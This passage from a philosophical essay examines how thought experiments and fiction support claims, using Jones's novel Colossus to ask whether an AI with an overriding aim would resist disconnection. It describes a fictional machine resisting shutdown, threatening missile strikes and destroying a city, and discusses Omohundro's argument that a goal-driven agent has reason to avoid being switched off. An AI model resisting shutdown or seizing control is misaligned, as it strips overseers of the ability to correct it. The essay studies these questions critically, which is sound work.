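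The other half of the explanation comes from mathematics. The logician Kurt Gödel held that mathematical objects exist independently of us and that we have "something like a perception" of them. If we can perceive some abstract entities, and laws are abstract entities, then perhaps we can perceive laws too. Brown presents this as a possibility and thinks it happens in thought experiments.

### Pictures and darts

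Brown uses picture proofs to make this kind of perception seem less strange. In one, a staircase of small squares, with one in the top row, two in the next, and so on down to n, represents the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. A diagonal line divides the staircase into half of a large n-by-n square, with area n²/2, and n small half-squares, with total area n/2. The sum is therefore n²/2 + n/2. For n = 4 this gives 8 + 2 = 10, which matches 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. Norton would say that the real evidence is the standard proof by mathematical induction, which shows that if the formula holds for one number, it also holds for the next. When Brown asked audiences of mathematicians whether they saw induction in the picture, about half said they did and the other half insisted they did not.

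Brown's more ambitious example concerns how many points there are on a line. Infinite collections come in different sizes, and the whole numbers have the smallest infinite size, while the points on a line have a larger one. The continuum hypothesis is the conjecture that there is no size in between, and the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. In 1986 Christopher Freiling argued against it by imagining two darts thrown at random at a line. If the hypothesis is true, we can put all the points in an order, different from left to right, in which each point has no more predecessors than there are whole numbers. Such a small collection takes up no length, so the chance of hitting it with a random dart is zero. But one dart always lands on a predecessor of the point that the other dart hits, so an event with zero probability would happen every time.

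In *Peeking into Plato's Heaven* (2004), Brown calls this only a possible refutation, and he accepts that few mathematicians are convinced. But he thinks that if it works, it cannot be an argument. The standard axioms don't settle the question, so the answer can't be deduced from them, and the reasoning feels too tight to be merely inductive. He suspects that we perceive something about the randomness and independence of the darts, though he isn't sure what. Norton thinks the reasoning is just an informal argument. We know that a dart seldom hits the thin wires on a real dartboard, and we infer that it would never hit infinitely thin ones. Norton's view seems stronger, because Freiling's reasoning can still be an argument if it adds a premise to the standard axioms.

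### When the mind's eye is wrong

In *Comments and Replies*, Brown (2007) says the main complaint in his critics' papers is that his Platonism is unworkable. Norton's version is that nobody can say when Platonic perception succeeds and when it fails. Brown answers that people trusted their eyes long before anyone knew about light and the retina, and they were right to. Norton accepts this but replies that even people who know nothing about optics soon learn when not to trust their eyes. They find that they see nothing with both eyes covered, judge depth badly with one covered, and see less well in dim light or from far away. Norton argues that we have no comparable signs when we misperceive a law of nature.

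Brown and Yiftach Fehige offer a partial reply in their Stanford Encyclopedia entry. They say that someone who is drunk or inattentive will probably not intuit much of philosophical value, and that psychologists may be able to identify other conditions that help or hinder intuition. Knowing these conditions would help us discount careless thinkers, but it would not help when two sober and attentive physicists reach opposite conclusions, which is when we most need to know whose insight to trust.

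Galileo's own career contains a case of this kind. Philosophers usually give little attention to the restriction of his argument to bodies of the same material, but El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo’s Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, shows why it matters. Galileo had already used the tied bodies in *De Motu*, an unpublished manuscript of about 1590. He went on to argue there that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their density, so that gold would fall faster than wood. He later gave up that theory but kept the thought experiment.

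The two are consistent. Suppose two bodies of equal size, with densities of eight and four, fall through a vacuum at speeds of eight and four. Tied together, they have an average density of six, so they fall at six, between the two speeds, as Galileo's reasoning requires. Density is an intensive property, like the redness in Brown's example. So Galileo himself once held a false theory that fills the gap Brown uses to show that Galileo's law is not a truth of logic.

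By 1638 Galileo had other reasons to reject it. He reported that a gold ball falling 100 cubits through air would beat a copper one by less than four fingers, whereas in mercury gold sinks and copper floats. The thinner the medium, the smaller the difference, so he thought it "highly probable" that in a vacuum there would be none. He also noted that a lead ball pulls further and further ahead of an inflated bladder as they fall. Their densities stay the same, so he blamed the growing gap on the air.

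Galileo could not tell from the thought experiment which theory was right, and he needed observations of falling bodies to choose between them. Brown allows that insight is fallible, so he could say that the young Galileo misperceived the law and the old Galileo saw it clearly. But the need for observations is strong evidence against Brown's first claim, at least if the knowledge is supposed to be that all bodies fall alike. The thought experiment still refutes Aristotle, but that alone does not make it Platonic.

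### Where the first judgements come from

To see a general law in Galileo's case, people first have to judge that this small stone would hold back this large one. In *Modelling Intuitions and Thought Experiments*, the philosopher Nenad Miščević asks where such judgements come from, since they seem to come before the general insight and so can't be derived from it. He thinks people reason with mental models, an idea Norton tried to absorb into his own theory.

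The history again suggests that experience plays a part. In 1590 Galileo supported the judgement with everyday examples. A piece of wood falls faster than an inflated bladder, and he thought it plain that the two tied together would fall at a speed in between. That looks very much like old data, which Brown's third claim rules out. Grundmann thinks Brown has some reply, because people who follow Galileo's reasoning don't seem to consult a general rule about how speeds combine. But they may be using a skill that experience has trained. A hiker who wonders whether she can jump a stream may picture the jump and get the right answer without inferring it from premises, though she could not do this without years of walking and jumping. If imagination works like this in Galileo's case, the judgement is neither the conclusion of an argument of Norton's kind nor a priori.

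Grundmann also attacks the step from mathematics to laws. We can see some light waves but not ultraviolet ones, and in the same way we might perceive numbers but not laws. If laws are contingent, we have a particular reason to expect this. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so we can know them without knowing which world we are in. But to know which contingent laws hold here, we need to know something about the actual world, and we can't learn that by perceiving abstract entities.

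A Platonist could avoid this problem by holding that the laws could not have been different. But we can easily conceive of light travelling twice as fast as it does, so the Platonist would have to deny that conceiving of something is a good sign that it is possible. Grundmann adds that if we could perceive laws of nature, it would be odd that physicists have needed so many laboratories. He argues that Brown's version of Platonism explains physics badly, and this seems right. He does not think any objection refutes Platonism in general, and he rejects some popular ones, such as the claim that we can know only about things that affect us causally.

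### Is there a law in *Colossus*?

Brown takes his examples from science, mathematics and philosophy, so his account's implications for *Colossus* have to be inferred. To have a Platonic insight while reading the novel, a reader would have to see a law, and most of the plot offers no plausible candidate. For example, the story would have made just as much sense if Jones had kept Colossus and Guardian enemies throughout, even though their alliance, perhaps the most surprising turn in the book, may seem inevitable afterwards.

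A better candidate is the link between having an aim and having a reason to avoid being stopped, which does feel like something a reader suddenly sees. But the link is unlike a law of nature, which on Brown's account could have been different. If we were told that an engineer wanted above all to finish a bridge and knew that dismissal would prevent it, but had no reason to avoid dismissal, we would wonder what "wanted" meant. Changing the laws of physics would not help us make sense of her. This suggests that readers know the link because they understand what aims and reasons are.

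Grundmann explains philosophical thought experiments this way. In one example, Smith has always seen his colleague Jones driving a Ford, and concludes that someone in the office owns one. Jones has sold his car and drives a rented one, but another colleague owns a Ford. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most people judge that he doesn't know it. We can agree just by understanding the concept of knowledge, without researching offices or cars. Grundmann prefers this explanation to Platonic perception because such cases usually show that a definition is wrong without revealing the right one. Someone who could see directly what knowledge is would presumably see the right definition too.

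Brown does extend Platonic insight to philosophy, so he could say that readers of *Colossus* perceive a relation between two abstract properties, having an aim and having a reason. This would make little difference to what they learn about AI, because the relation holds for the bridge engineer as much as for the machine, and it concerns reasons rather than behaviour. A machine might have a stronger reason to accept disconnection, fail to notice that anyone was planning it, or be so badly built that its reasons had little effect on what it did.

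### How little a rival story needs

Critics can resist a thought experiment without finding a false premise, by telling the story again with a different outcome. Brown calls this a counter thought experiment, the subject of his paper *Counter Thought Experiments* (2007). Newton, for example, imagined a universe empty except for two balls joined by a cord. The cord is taut but the balls don't move together, and Newton explained this by saying that they are rotating relative to space itself. The physicist Ernst Mach rejected Newton's outcome and replied that in such a universe the balls would move together.

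Nobody can empty the universe to test Mach's version against Newton's. But Mach's can succeed even if it is wrong, because it only has to make us less sure of Newton's. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a counter thought experiment to a defence lawyer's alternative account of the evidence. The jury doesn't have to believe the account to acquit, as long as it is plausible enough to raise a reasonable doubt.

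How much doubt is reasonable depends on the claim. The rival story of the obedient machine refutes a conditional claim about what would always happen, even if few real machines would be like that, but an unlikely exception hardly matters to a claim about what would usually happen. Just as an acquittal doesn't prove innocence, the rival story gives no reason to think that real machines will be obedient.

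A rival to the full five-premise argument is much harder to write. The novelist would have to keep every premise, including the overriding aim, the foresight and the missiles, and still have Colossus wait quietly while technicians disconnected it. Readers would want to know why, and explaining that Colossus also cared about obedience, or hadn't noticed the technicians, would contradict one of the premises.

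This low standard for rivals is also a problem for Brown's favourite example. Galileo himself believed for a time that denser bodies fall faster, and a world in which they do is an adequate counter thought experiment to the claim that his stones reveal a universal law of fall.

### What remains for the three claims

Brown's view that the laws of nature are contingent is compatible with the possibility claim, since a coherent story describes something that could happen under some laws. But a Platonist reader is no better placed than an empiricist to tell whether it could happen under ours.

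The conditional claim gets some a priori support, but less than readers may feel they have. The novel can vividly show that an agent with an aim has a reason to avoid being stopped when stopping would defeat the aim. Readers can know this without observing any machines, and we can explain how without Brown's theory. But to conclude that the machine would in fact resist, readers need the other premises, which insight into abstract properties does not supply.

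The likelihood claim falls outside Brown's account because it depends on what companies choose to build. Even if every existing AI system had one overriding aim and resisted disconnection, that might be a true generalisation with no law behind it, like the fact that all the books in Bob's office are in English. Someone would have to examine the systems to find out whether it was true.

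## Gendler: what imagining a scenario adds to an argument

Tamar Szabó Gendler, a philosopher at Yale University, agrees with empiricists that whatever we learn from an imagined case comes from experience, but she thinks that picturing the case can help us use that experience in a way that a list of premises cannot. She therefore accepts neither Norton's view that a thought experiment can prove nothing that an argument could not, nor Brown's view that the best ones reveal laws of nature directly. If she is right, the numbered argument about *Colossus* may leave out something that readers of the novel learn.

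Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, argues that thinking about particular things in an imagined scenario can give a person good reason to believe a conclusion that a plain argument could not justify from the same starting information. Picha (2011), in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*, separates this from two claims that sound similar. The first is that some argument reaches Galileo's conclusion. This is obviously true, since any physics textbook contains one, so Norton needs to show more than that. The second is that some people can follow a story but not a proof, which is also obvious but shows only that stories are good for teaching.

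### Four ways out for an Aristotelian

Galileo argued that, on Aristotle's view, a large stone tied to a small one would have to fall both more slowly and faster than the large stone alone. An Aristotelian who accepts this must give something up, but logic doesn't require giving up the rule that speed is proportional to weight. Picha lists four ways Gendler finds to keep the rule. To see how they work, suppose the stones weigh eight and four and fall at speeds of eight and four.

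1. Nothing in physics fixes the speed of bodies that are tied together. The rule covers single bodies only, so it gives no speed for the pair.
2. Nothing in physics fixes the weight of bodies that are tied together. There is then no reason to call the pair heavier than the large stone.
3. It matters whether the tied stones are still two bodies or have become one. If they are still two, weight and speed both average out, at six. If they have become one, both add up, to twelve.
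4. It matters how firmly the stones are connected. With a loose thread between them, weight and speed are both close to six, and with strong glue both are close to twelve.

None of these contradicts itself, and in the last two the speed stays proportional to the weight throughout. But they are very hard to believe when you picture the stones. An average of six would require two bodies together to weigh less than the heavier one alone, and anyone who has carried two bags of shopping knows that they don't. If the stones fall side by side with a slack string between them and someone slowly tightens it, then on the third way out the two bodies must at some moment become one and suddenly double their speed. The fourth avoids the sudden jump, but gluing the stones together would still make them fall almost twice as fast.

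A plain argument can block the same four ways out if it has two more premises. One is that physics determines the speed and weight of bodies, tied or untied, which blocks the first two. The other is that physics does not determine how many bodies there are, so we can choose whether to count the tied stones as one thing or two. This blocks the third and fourth, but an Aristotelian could reasonably reject it, because Aristotle thought that a horse really is one thing, while a heap is only a collection. On Gendler's account, the argument convinces only people who already accept some disputed metaphysics, whereas the thought experiment convinces anyone who can picture two stones and a string, because part of its function is "to bring the Aristotelian to accept certain premises".

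### A plainer argument

Picha replies that the argument looks weak only because Gendler words it badly. Her two premises are that natural speed is "mediative", meaning that the speed of a whole lies between the speeds of its parts, and that weight is additive. Put so abstractly, they seem to need a defence. Picha's version of the first premise is that if two bodies are connected, the slower one will slow down the faster one. This is just as general, since it mentions no particular stones or speeds, but few people would think of questioning it. He also restores the Aristotelian rule as the starting assumption, so that the argument uses the opponents' own premise against them, as Galileo's did.

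Picha then uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to explain why the extra metaphysics isn't needed. Toulmin separates the facts in an argument from the "warrant", the rule that connects them to the conclusion. In "Peter is a librarian, librarians can read, so Peter can read", the warrant is that librarians can read. A warrant may have further support, which Toulmin calls its backing, but this need not be anyone's reason for believing it. Most people believe Pythagoras's theorem because a teacher told them, and they learn the proof later. Similarly, Gendler's two metaphysical premises could support the claim that slow bodies hold back fast ones, but people believe it because they once ran hand in hand with a slower child. Picha concludes that the stones in Galileo's story only illustrate principles that readers already accept.

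This is a good answer for Galileo's case. With Picha's plain premises, the argument blocks the four ways out about as firmly as the story does. *Parts of Falling Objects* (2022) expresses the reasoning in the formal theory of parts and wholes, but has to add a principle Galileo never stated.

But Picha may give imagination too little credit. He accepts that the details help readers see that familiar principles also hold for falling bodies. Readers have no experience of falling while holding hands with a slower companion, so they need some reason to extend the principle from running to falling. In Galileo's dialogue, Simplicio resists this step, and Salviati persuades him with the examples of the load on the shoulders and the lance. Imagining these cases removes a doubt about a premise, which is close to what Gendler says imagination does. Picha doesn't claim that an argument could replace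 every thought experiment without loss.

### Choosing what to give up

Gendler's view develops Thomas Kuhn's idea that thought experiments can repair people's concepts. One of Kuhn's examples, also from Galileo, concerns the concept of speed. Suppose one ball drops straight down while another rolls without friction down a long slope from the same height. The first ball reaches the bottom sooner, so it seems faster. But both balls are moving at the same speed when they reach the bottom, so neither seems faster. The puzzle disappears once people distinguish average speed from speed at an instant, which Aristotle's followers had not clearly done.

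Norton replies that arguments can change concepts too. His best example is Bertrand Russell's paradox. Mathematicians had assumed that every property defines a set containing everything that has it. Russell considered the property of being a set that is not a member of itself. If the set of all such sets is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Mathematicians had to give up the assumption, and this changed the concept of a set. Norton also cites Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, which showed that being true is not the same as being provable.

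These examples show that arguments can reform concepts. But Russell's paradox left open what should replace the old assumption, and in 1908 Russell and Ernst Zermelo published two different repairs. Norton accepts that a contradiction doesn't settle which belief to drop. He thinks the choice depends largely on how someone sets up the argument and on a scientist's wider interests. But he denies that a story helps people choose correctly. His evidence is the example of the rod and the slot, where the story distracts people from the false premise that the rod and slot stay parallel in both views.

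So imagining the scenario helped people find the mistake in Galileo's case but led them to the wrong one in Norton's. This is most likely because people have handled stones and string all their lives but have never watched a rod pass at close to the speed of light. Their sense of what "parallel" means comes from slow objects and is unreliable for fast ones. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a set of everything seems perfectly plausible to people without training in logic, because familiar things such as books and tables come in sets. The idea loses its appeal only after they work through the contradictions.

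### Elephants in the living room

Gendler gave a fuller account of how imagining works in a 2004 paper, *Thought Experiments Rethought – and Reperceived*. She asks readers to think of their neighbour's living room. If someone painted the walls bright green, would they clash with the carpet? If someone took out the furniture, would four elephants fit comfortably? If only one elephant stayed, would there be room to cycle round it without tipping over?

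Most people have never considered these questions, and few know the floor area of the room or the dimensions of an elephant. They answer by picturing the room, putting the elephants in and looking. Gendler calls beliefs formed this way quasi-observational, because the person seems to read the answer off an image much as they would from a real room with elephants in it. She accepts that the method can go wrong, but thinks it is reliable enough in some circumstances to justify the beliefs it produces.

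Psychological evidence suggests that people do use mental images this way. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made from cubes and asked whether both drawings showed the same object. People were nearly always right, and they took longer to answer the further one object would have to turn to match the other, as if they were turning it in their minds at a steady speed.

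Norton's imagined perpetual motion machine, with a shiny brass meter showing surplus electricity, is a counterexample to the view that an image is evidence merely because it is vivid. The picture can be as clear as the one of the elephants, yet it shows something impossible. Gendler need not hold that vividness is enough, because the two cases differ in where the result comes from. People who picture the living room don't know whether the elephants fit until they try it. Norton decides in advance that the meter will show a surplus, so he learns nothing new by picturing it.

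The distinction matters for fiction because a novelist decides nearly all the results. Norton quotes Gendler's description of thought experimenters as people who ask themselves what they would "say/judge/expect" in the circumstances and then find out. A novelist usually gives them the answer on the next page. Readers could make a fairer test by closing *Colossus* after the two leaders cut the link and asking themselves what they expect to happen. Readers who already expect the machines to threaten someone have formed that expectation themselves, while those who are surprised by the missiles and find them inevitable only afterwards have taken it from Jones.

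### Where the information comes from

Gendler draws on the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, who thought that imagined cases give people access to their tacit knowledge, which he called "instinctive". Picha describes Mach's view of the mind as a storeroom in which some shelves are well lit and others are dark. The beliefs in the dark still affect what people do, and a thought experiment brings some of them into the light. For example, when people see at once that Stevin's loop of chain can't turn forever, they rely on a lifetime of seeing things stop. The living room example works the same way. People have seen the room and have seen elephants, at least on film, but they have had no reason to compare the two until Gendler asks.

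Whether people gain new knowledge this way depends on whether knowing something requires being aware of one's reasons for believing it. If it does, they learn something new when they become aware of the belief. Otherwise, they knew the answer all along. In either case, they must have had the experience beforehand.

Mach also thought that people extend their experience by varying one thing at a time. In an example that Norton retells, someone imagines a stone falling from higher and higher up. Even at the height of the moon, they would expect it to fall, though less strongly. The moon is also made of rock, so perhaps it is falling too. This is a brilliant thought, but the experience behind it covers only the first few metres. Other people's confident guesses about the heavens were wrong, and only measurements of the moon's motion showed that this one was right.

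Nancy Nersessian and Nenad Miščević each proposed in 1992 that people use mental models in thought experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nersessian holds that a thought experiment's text works like a manual for building the model. The model is not made of sentences, and manipulating it can reveal features of a situation that would be hard to derive by applying rules to sentences. This would explain why readers can answer questions that the text never mentions. The account's main difficulty is explaining how such a model can give someone a reason to accept or reject a sentence.

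Norton could still say, as he does about the fork and the knife, that a reliable model is just an argument in another form. If he is right, an argument could capture whatever people learn from picturing the elephants. But most people couldn't write that argument, because they don't know which of their memories they are using. Readers who want to know whether to trust an imagined result will find it more useful to ask what experience went into it.

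An imagined result deserves trust only if the person imagining it has relevant experience, preferably experience that has corrected their mistakes. Someone who has moved a lot of furniture is good at picturing whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase, because earlier sofas got stuck. Even long experience is not always enough. In the 1980s the psychologist Michael McCloskey found that many people think a ball dropped by someone walking will fall straight down, although it keeps moving forward as it falls.

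### The people in *Colossus*

Readers bring a lot of relevant experience to the human characters in *Colossus*, and the President is the easiest to recognise. In the review blog Speculiction's summary (2026), he hears that the machine is ready and the next day announces to the world that he will cut the military by 70 per cent and give Colossus control. Most readers have known someone in charge who was tired of a responsibility, heard that an expert system would take it over, and announced the change before anyone had tried it. They also know how hard it is for such a person to admit a mistake afterwards. If they find the scene convincing, it is partly because they have seen smaller versions of it.

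The Soviet government behaves as rivals often do. It announces Guardian almost at once, then puts the machine into service too. Anyone who has watched two shops, or two brothers, try to outdo each other can see why neither side wants to stop and check. Readers in 1966 had also lived through twenty years in which each superpower copied the other's weapons, so they based their sense of how the rivalry would go on events they had followed in the news.

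Forbin later becomes the machine's prisoner and spokesman. According to a plot summary from the library-database company EBSCO, he gets private visits from his colleague Cleo Markham by telling Colossus that people need regular sexual activity. Markham, who loves him, carries messages between him and the people planning sabotage.

This episode shows how little of a scene a reader may be able to judge. Readers know that prisoners invent excuses to see visitors, that a guard might not press for details on this subject, and that people take risks for those they love. But the plan also depends on Colossus believing the excuse, which it does because the subject is beyond its understanding. A reader has no experience that could show whether a machine able to outthink every scientist alive would be fooled.

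The surrender to the machines is also a mixed case. The leaders restore the link after the missiles are in the air, and readers who have seen people give in to a credible threat will find that natural. Fewer have seen how governments act within minutes of a nuclear strike. Readers may be imagining a frightened individual and assuming that a frightened cabinet would do the same, although a cabinet also has generals, procedures and people who disagree.

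### Filling in the machine

Jones describes the White House in some detail but says much less about how Colossus weighs one outcome against another. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes objected to thought experiments that leave out this kind of background, such as Derek Parfit's imagined people who split in two like amoebas. She thought we would have no idea what to say about such people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers her conclusion too sweeping but agrees that a case is better when it includes more of the relevant detail. When a novel leaves such detail out, readers have to supply it from the minds they know well, which for most of them are only human ones.

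Descriptions of the book show how easily this happens. Its publisher, Hachette Australia, describes Forbin's alarm when Colossus "asks" to communicate with Guardian, because a machine like that shouldn't be able to ask for anything. Such a request would suggest curiosity or loneliness in a person, but a computer can make one simply because its program needs data. Kirkus Reviews picked out the phrase "busy self-important chatter of the teletype", which attributes human self-importance to a remote-controlled typewriter.

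According to the website Worlds Without End, Colossus's designers made it unable to understand emotion so that it would decide faster and more logically. The same description calls the machine "him" and blames the danger on its lack of empathy. Readers readily picture someone without empathy as a cold tyrant, but tyrants also enjoy power, resent insults and fear being overthrown. Taking away a machine's empathy doesn't give it any of these emotions, and Jones's premise gives readers no reason to add them.

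Some events in the story fit more than one account of the machine. Colossus destroys Los Angeles as punishment for sabotage. An angry ruler might do that for revenge, and a calculating machine might do it to discourage the next attempt. The two would behave differently if further sabotage became impossible, because the ruler might still want revenge while the machine would have nothing left to deter. Colossus also predicts that Forbin will come to love it. A reader may take this as vanity, but it could be a forecast with no wish behind it. Readers who choose between these accounts by asking how a person would feel are wrongly relying on their experience of people to judge a machine.

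The same problem affects the scenes in which people try to stop Colossus. Being switched off resembles being killed, and readers know how hard people fight for their lives, so the machine's resistance may seem obvious to them for a reason unrelated to its mission. Omohundro's chess robot has a motive to avoid destruction without fearing anything. A reader who imagines fear may also conclude that the machine will resist, but would expect panic, bargaining and perhaps relief at a promise of safety as well, none of which follows from having an aim.

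Someone who expects a peacekeeping machine to stay obedient can avoid the conclusion of the five-premise argument, much as the Aristotelian could avoid Galileo's. They can say that the machine would treat its government's wishes as part of its mission, that it would let another machine take over, or that it would never think about the technicians. These replies seem naive to a reader in the middle of *Colossus*, just as the idea of glue doubling a stone's speed seems absurd. But our experience with stones and glue justifies rejecting that idea, and readers in 1966 had no comparable experience with thinking machines. The novel can make the replies seem wrong without giving anyone a reason to think they are.

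Many readers now regularly use AI systems that are better than they are at a wide range of tasks, and this experience may correct some of the older pictures of AI. But it mostly involves systems that help with a task and stop when the user closes the window, so it is weak evidence about a system that controls missiles and has a reason to prevent its own disconnection. It could make readers too relaxed as easily as the novel could make them too afraid. Systems that learn from human writing may also pick up human patterns of behaviour, in which case guesses based on human motives would sometimes be right. Finding out whether they do requires testing them.

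### Machines and institutions

Gendler's account supports the possibility claim slightly better than Norton's does, but only the part about human behavior. Readers can draw on real experience to judge that people could build a machine like Colossus, give it control and be unable to take it back. Readers can also imagine the machine then turning on its builders, but that is weak evidence that engineers could build such a machine, since people can imagine a perpetual motion machine even though it is impossible to build.

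Imagining the scenario adds almost nothing to the conditional claim, because the claim is about what a machine would do, and readers have either no experience of that or the wrong kind. The reasoning about aims and disconnection is still good, but it was already in the argument. The vivid scenes make readers more confident in the claim without further supporting it.

The novel could help with the likelihood claim in one limited way. How often machines have the means to resist depends on what people choose to build and how much control they hand over, and readers know something about people. The White House scene may remind them of reasons to expect that somebody will give a machine too much control. But they can't learn from the scene how often this will happen, or how the machine will then behave.

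Gendler's account works better for a fourth kind of claim, about how institutions respond. *Colossus* suggests that governments afraid of a rival will put a system into service before they understand it, and that leaders who have publicly praised a system will be slow to act on warnings about it. A reader who finds these scenes believable may be recognising something they have often seen in the workplace or in the news but never stated. Norton would rightly say that the support comes entirely from what the reader already knew. But an unstated belief is hard to use in an argument, and the novel can help the reader state it.

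Hachette Australia notes that Jones was a naval commander in the Second World War, so he knew how orders pass down a chain of command and how officers treat equipment they can't inspect. That is some reason to take his portrayal of the officials more seriously than his portrayal of the computer, but not a strong one, since he also needed the officials to fail for the plot to work, and readers can't tell which details came from his time in the navy.

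Readers' own experience has a similar weakness. Someone who has worked in a government department has seen officials make decisions, while someone who has only watched political thrillers may be recognising a scene another writer invented. Both may feel equally sure that the President is true to life. Historians can at least check the claims about institutions. Records of how the two superpowers introduced their early-warning computers, and of what officials did about false alarms, would be better evidence than any reader's sense that the scenes are realistic.

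## Elgin: stories display features that can be recognised elsewhere

Someone who reads the White House scene in *Colossus* and thinks of a former employer has picked out a pattern in the story and recognised it in their own life. Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard University, thinks that both art and science advance understanding in this way. On her account, a novel can work as a sample does, by making a feature easy to see, without having to prove anything or reveal a law of nature.

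### Swatches and spilled paint

A tailor's swatch has a colour, pattern, texture and weave. It also has a size and an age, but customers know to ignore those. In the philosopher Nelson Goodman's terms, the swatch exemplifies the features that customers attend to. Elgin (1993), in *Understanding*, adopts Goodman's definition, on which an object exemplifies a feature when it has that feature and refers to it.

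Neither having a feature nor referring to it is enough alone. The word "herringbone" on a label refers to the pattern without having it. Paint spilled on a rug is visibly viscous, but nobody is using the spill to show anything. Most paintings give viewers no reason to think about the viscosity of their paint, but the clots, streaks and spatters in Jackson Pollock's *Number One* make viewers notice it. Elgin calls an object like this a "telling instance" of the feature.

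An object can exemplify features its maker didn't intend it to. A swatch that frays exemplifies shoddy cloth, whatever the manufacturer intended. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley designed their experiment to measure the earth's drift through the ether, but it came to exemplify the ether's absence. Similarly, *Colossus* may display things Jones never meant to show, such as how people in 1966 pictured a powerful computer as one enormous machine in one place.

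### From the laboratory to the country village

In her 2014 paper "Fiction as Thought Experiment", Elgin argues in two steps for treating novels this way. Borstner and Todorović (2025) set out both steps in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* before criticising them. Elgin begins with laboratory experiments, which do not copy nature. Scientists use distilled water to test whether water conducts electricity, because impurities might carry the current in a lake. Distilled water occurs nowhere in nature, but the result is informative because the water is pure. A thought experiment can separate things that no laboratory can. Every real pendulum meets friction, but a physicist can imagine one that doesn't and work out how it would swing.

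Elgin also extends her argument from thought experiments to fiction. If a short imagined case can isolate and display a feature, she sees no reason why a long one cannot. Jane Austen thought "three or four families in a country village" the right material for a novel, and Elgin compares this restriction to an experimenter's controls. In a study of real families, some unexamined influence might explain how they behaved. Austen can leave the Napoleonic wars out of *Pride and Prejudice* and show what happens without them. Borstner and Todorović object that novels contain too much irrelevant detail to isolate anything.

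Even a novel with no irrelevant detail would differ from an experiment in how it reaches its result. One of Elgin's examples is a computer simulation of a metal at absolute zero, in which electrical resistance disappears. As she says, nobody should trust the output if the programmers left out something that affects resistance. But once they have fixed their assumptions, they can't choose the output the way a novelist can choose what happens in a story.

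### Understanding and knowledge

Philosophers usually think of knowledge as true belief held for good reasons. Elgin points out that anyone who just wanted more knowledge could keep extending the multiplication tables for ever. Scientists take on risky questions because they want to understand a subject, and Elgin thinks that understanding differs from a stock of true beliefs. *Models in Scientific Understanding* describes understanding as a connected network of commitments that is "grounded in fact", responds to evidence and helps people to reason and act. A mechanic may understand carburettors very well without being able to explain them.

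On this view, people can understand more without believing anything new. Elgin compares two images of a woman holding her dead child, Michelangelo's *Pietà* and a figure in Picasso's *Guernica*. Michelangelo's sculpture expresses sorrow, while Picasso's figure expresses grief, which has anger in it. Someone who used to treat "sorrow" and "grief" as synonyms can now tell the emotions apart, although they may have no new belief about any actual person.

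How information is presented can matter as much as its content. On the day before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers faxed NASA their data on earlier flights. The printouts listed launch temperatures and several kinds of damage to the O-rings, the seals that failed in the cold the next day. The people deciding on the launch missed the evidence of danger because so much other information surrounded it. In Elgin's terms, the printouts had the pattern but did not exemplify it. A simple plot of elasticity against temperature, with no new measurements, might have saved the crew.

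The Challenger case is a good argument for the value of display, but the graph would have displayed a pattern in real measurements, which a novel doesn't have. Briesen (2021), in *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding*, sensibly argues that art is not a reliable source of beliefs about the world, as Elgin accepts, but that it can direct attention to overlooked features and so suggest hypotheses worth testing. He notes that even philosophers who reject the rest of Elgin's theory can accept this. He is less convinced by her further claim that artworks can be part of what someone understands, but the case of *Colossus* does not depend on that claim.

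### True enough

Scientists often understand things by means of descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law is

pV = nRT

where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of it, T its temperature above absolute zero and R a constant. The law holds exactly only if the molecules take up no space and don't attract one another, and no such gas exists. At 0 degrees Celsius and normal atmospheric pressure, the law predicts helium's volume to within a tenth of a per cent. It is out by about 1.5 per cent for ammonia, whose molecules attract one another more strongly. For a purpose that allows an error of 2 per cent, the law will do for both gases. If the limit is half a per cent, it will do only for helium.

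In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) calls such descriptions "felicitous falsehoods". They are true enough when they differ from the facts only in ways that don't matter for the purpose at hand. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) adds that the inaccuracy can be an advantage, because too much accurate detail hides patterns. For example, one pair of equations describes how predator and prey populations rise and fall together, whether the animals are foxes and rabbits or starfish and molluscs. A record of every fox's life would contain more facts but might hide this pattern.

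Critics dispute how useful the falsehoods are in themselves. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that they are useful only because they give access to truths that the model also contains. That seems the safer view of a novel, since readers who can't say which truth they learned from it have little reason to think they learned one.

Whether *Colossus* is true enough depends on which of its inaccuracies affect its reasoning about disconnection. Real AI systems don't live inside mountains or communicate by teletype, but this hardly matters to that reasoning. The machine's single overriding aim and its lack of any wish to stay correctable matter a great deal, and if real systems differ in these respects, the novel is wrong about the features that matter most. Chemists can measure how far ammonia departs from the ideal gas law, but readers in 1966 had no machine to compare with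 Colossus.

### How an invented machine can have features

A swatch exemplifies herringbone only because it is herringbone. The machine in *Colossus* doesn't exist, so it seems to have no features to display. Part of Elgin's answer, in her essay in Frigg and Hunter's collection *Beyond Mimesis and Convention* (2010), is that people can recognise a griffin picture without having seen a griffin, just as they can recognise a landscape without knowing the place. *Colossus* can therefore be a story about a rogue machine even if there has never been one.

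In 1993 Elgin held that works of art can have features metaphorically. A computer that simulates a metal at absolute zero is warm, but physicists can describe what happens in the simulation as very cold, and that description is the one that matters to them. Similarly, Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* is metaphorically discontented. Elgin insists that having a feature metaphorically is a way of really having it. This claim is hard to assess because, with enough ingenuity, people can describe almost anything metaphorically as almost anything else.

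Her later answer is clearer. A mathematical model of a pendulum has no mass to exemplify, but it exemplifies a number that could be the mass of a real pendulum. Paint companies' sample cards carry ink or dye rather than paint, but this doesn't matter to customers because the colour is the same. On this answer, *Colossus* exemplifies a pattern of events in which people give an order, a machine carries it out, and the result defeats their purpose. Jones's plot has this pattern, and real events could have it too.

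A paint card shows a paint's colour but can't keep rain off a door. Similarly, the novel shows a sequence of events but contains nothing that would make one lead to the next. Readers can therefore learn from it what pattern to look for, but not whether a real machine with the same aim as the fictional one would produce that pattern.

### From the sample to the cloth

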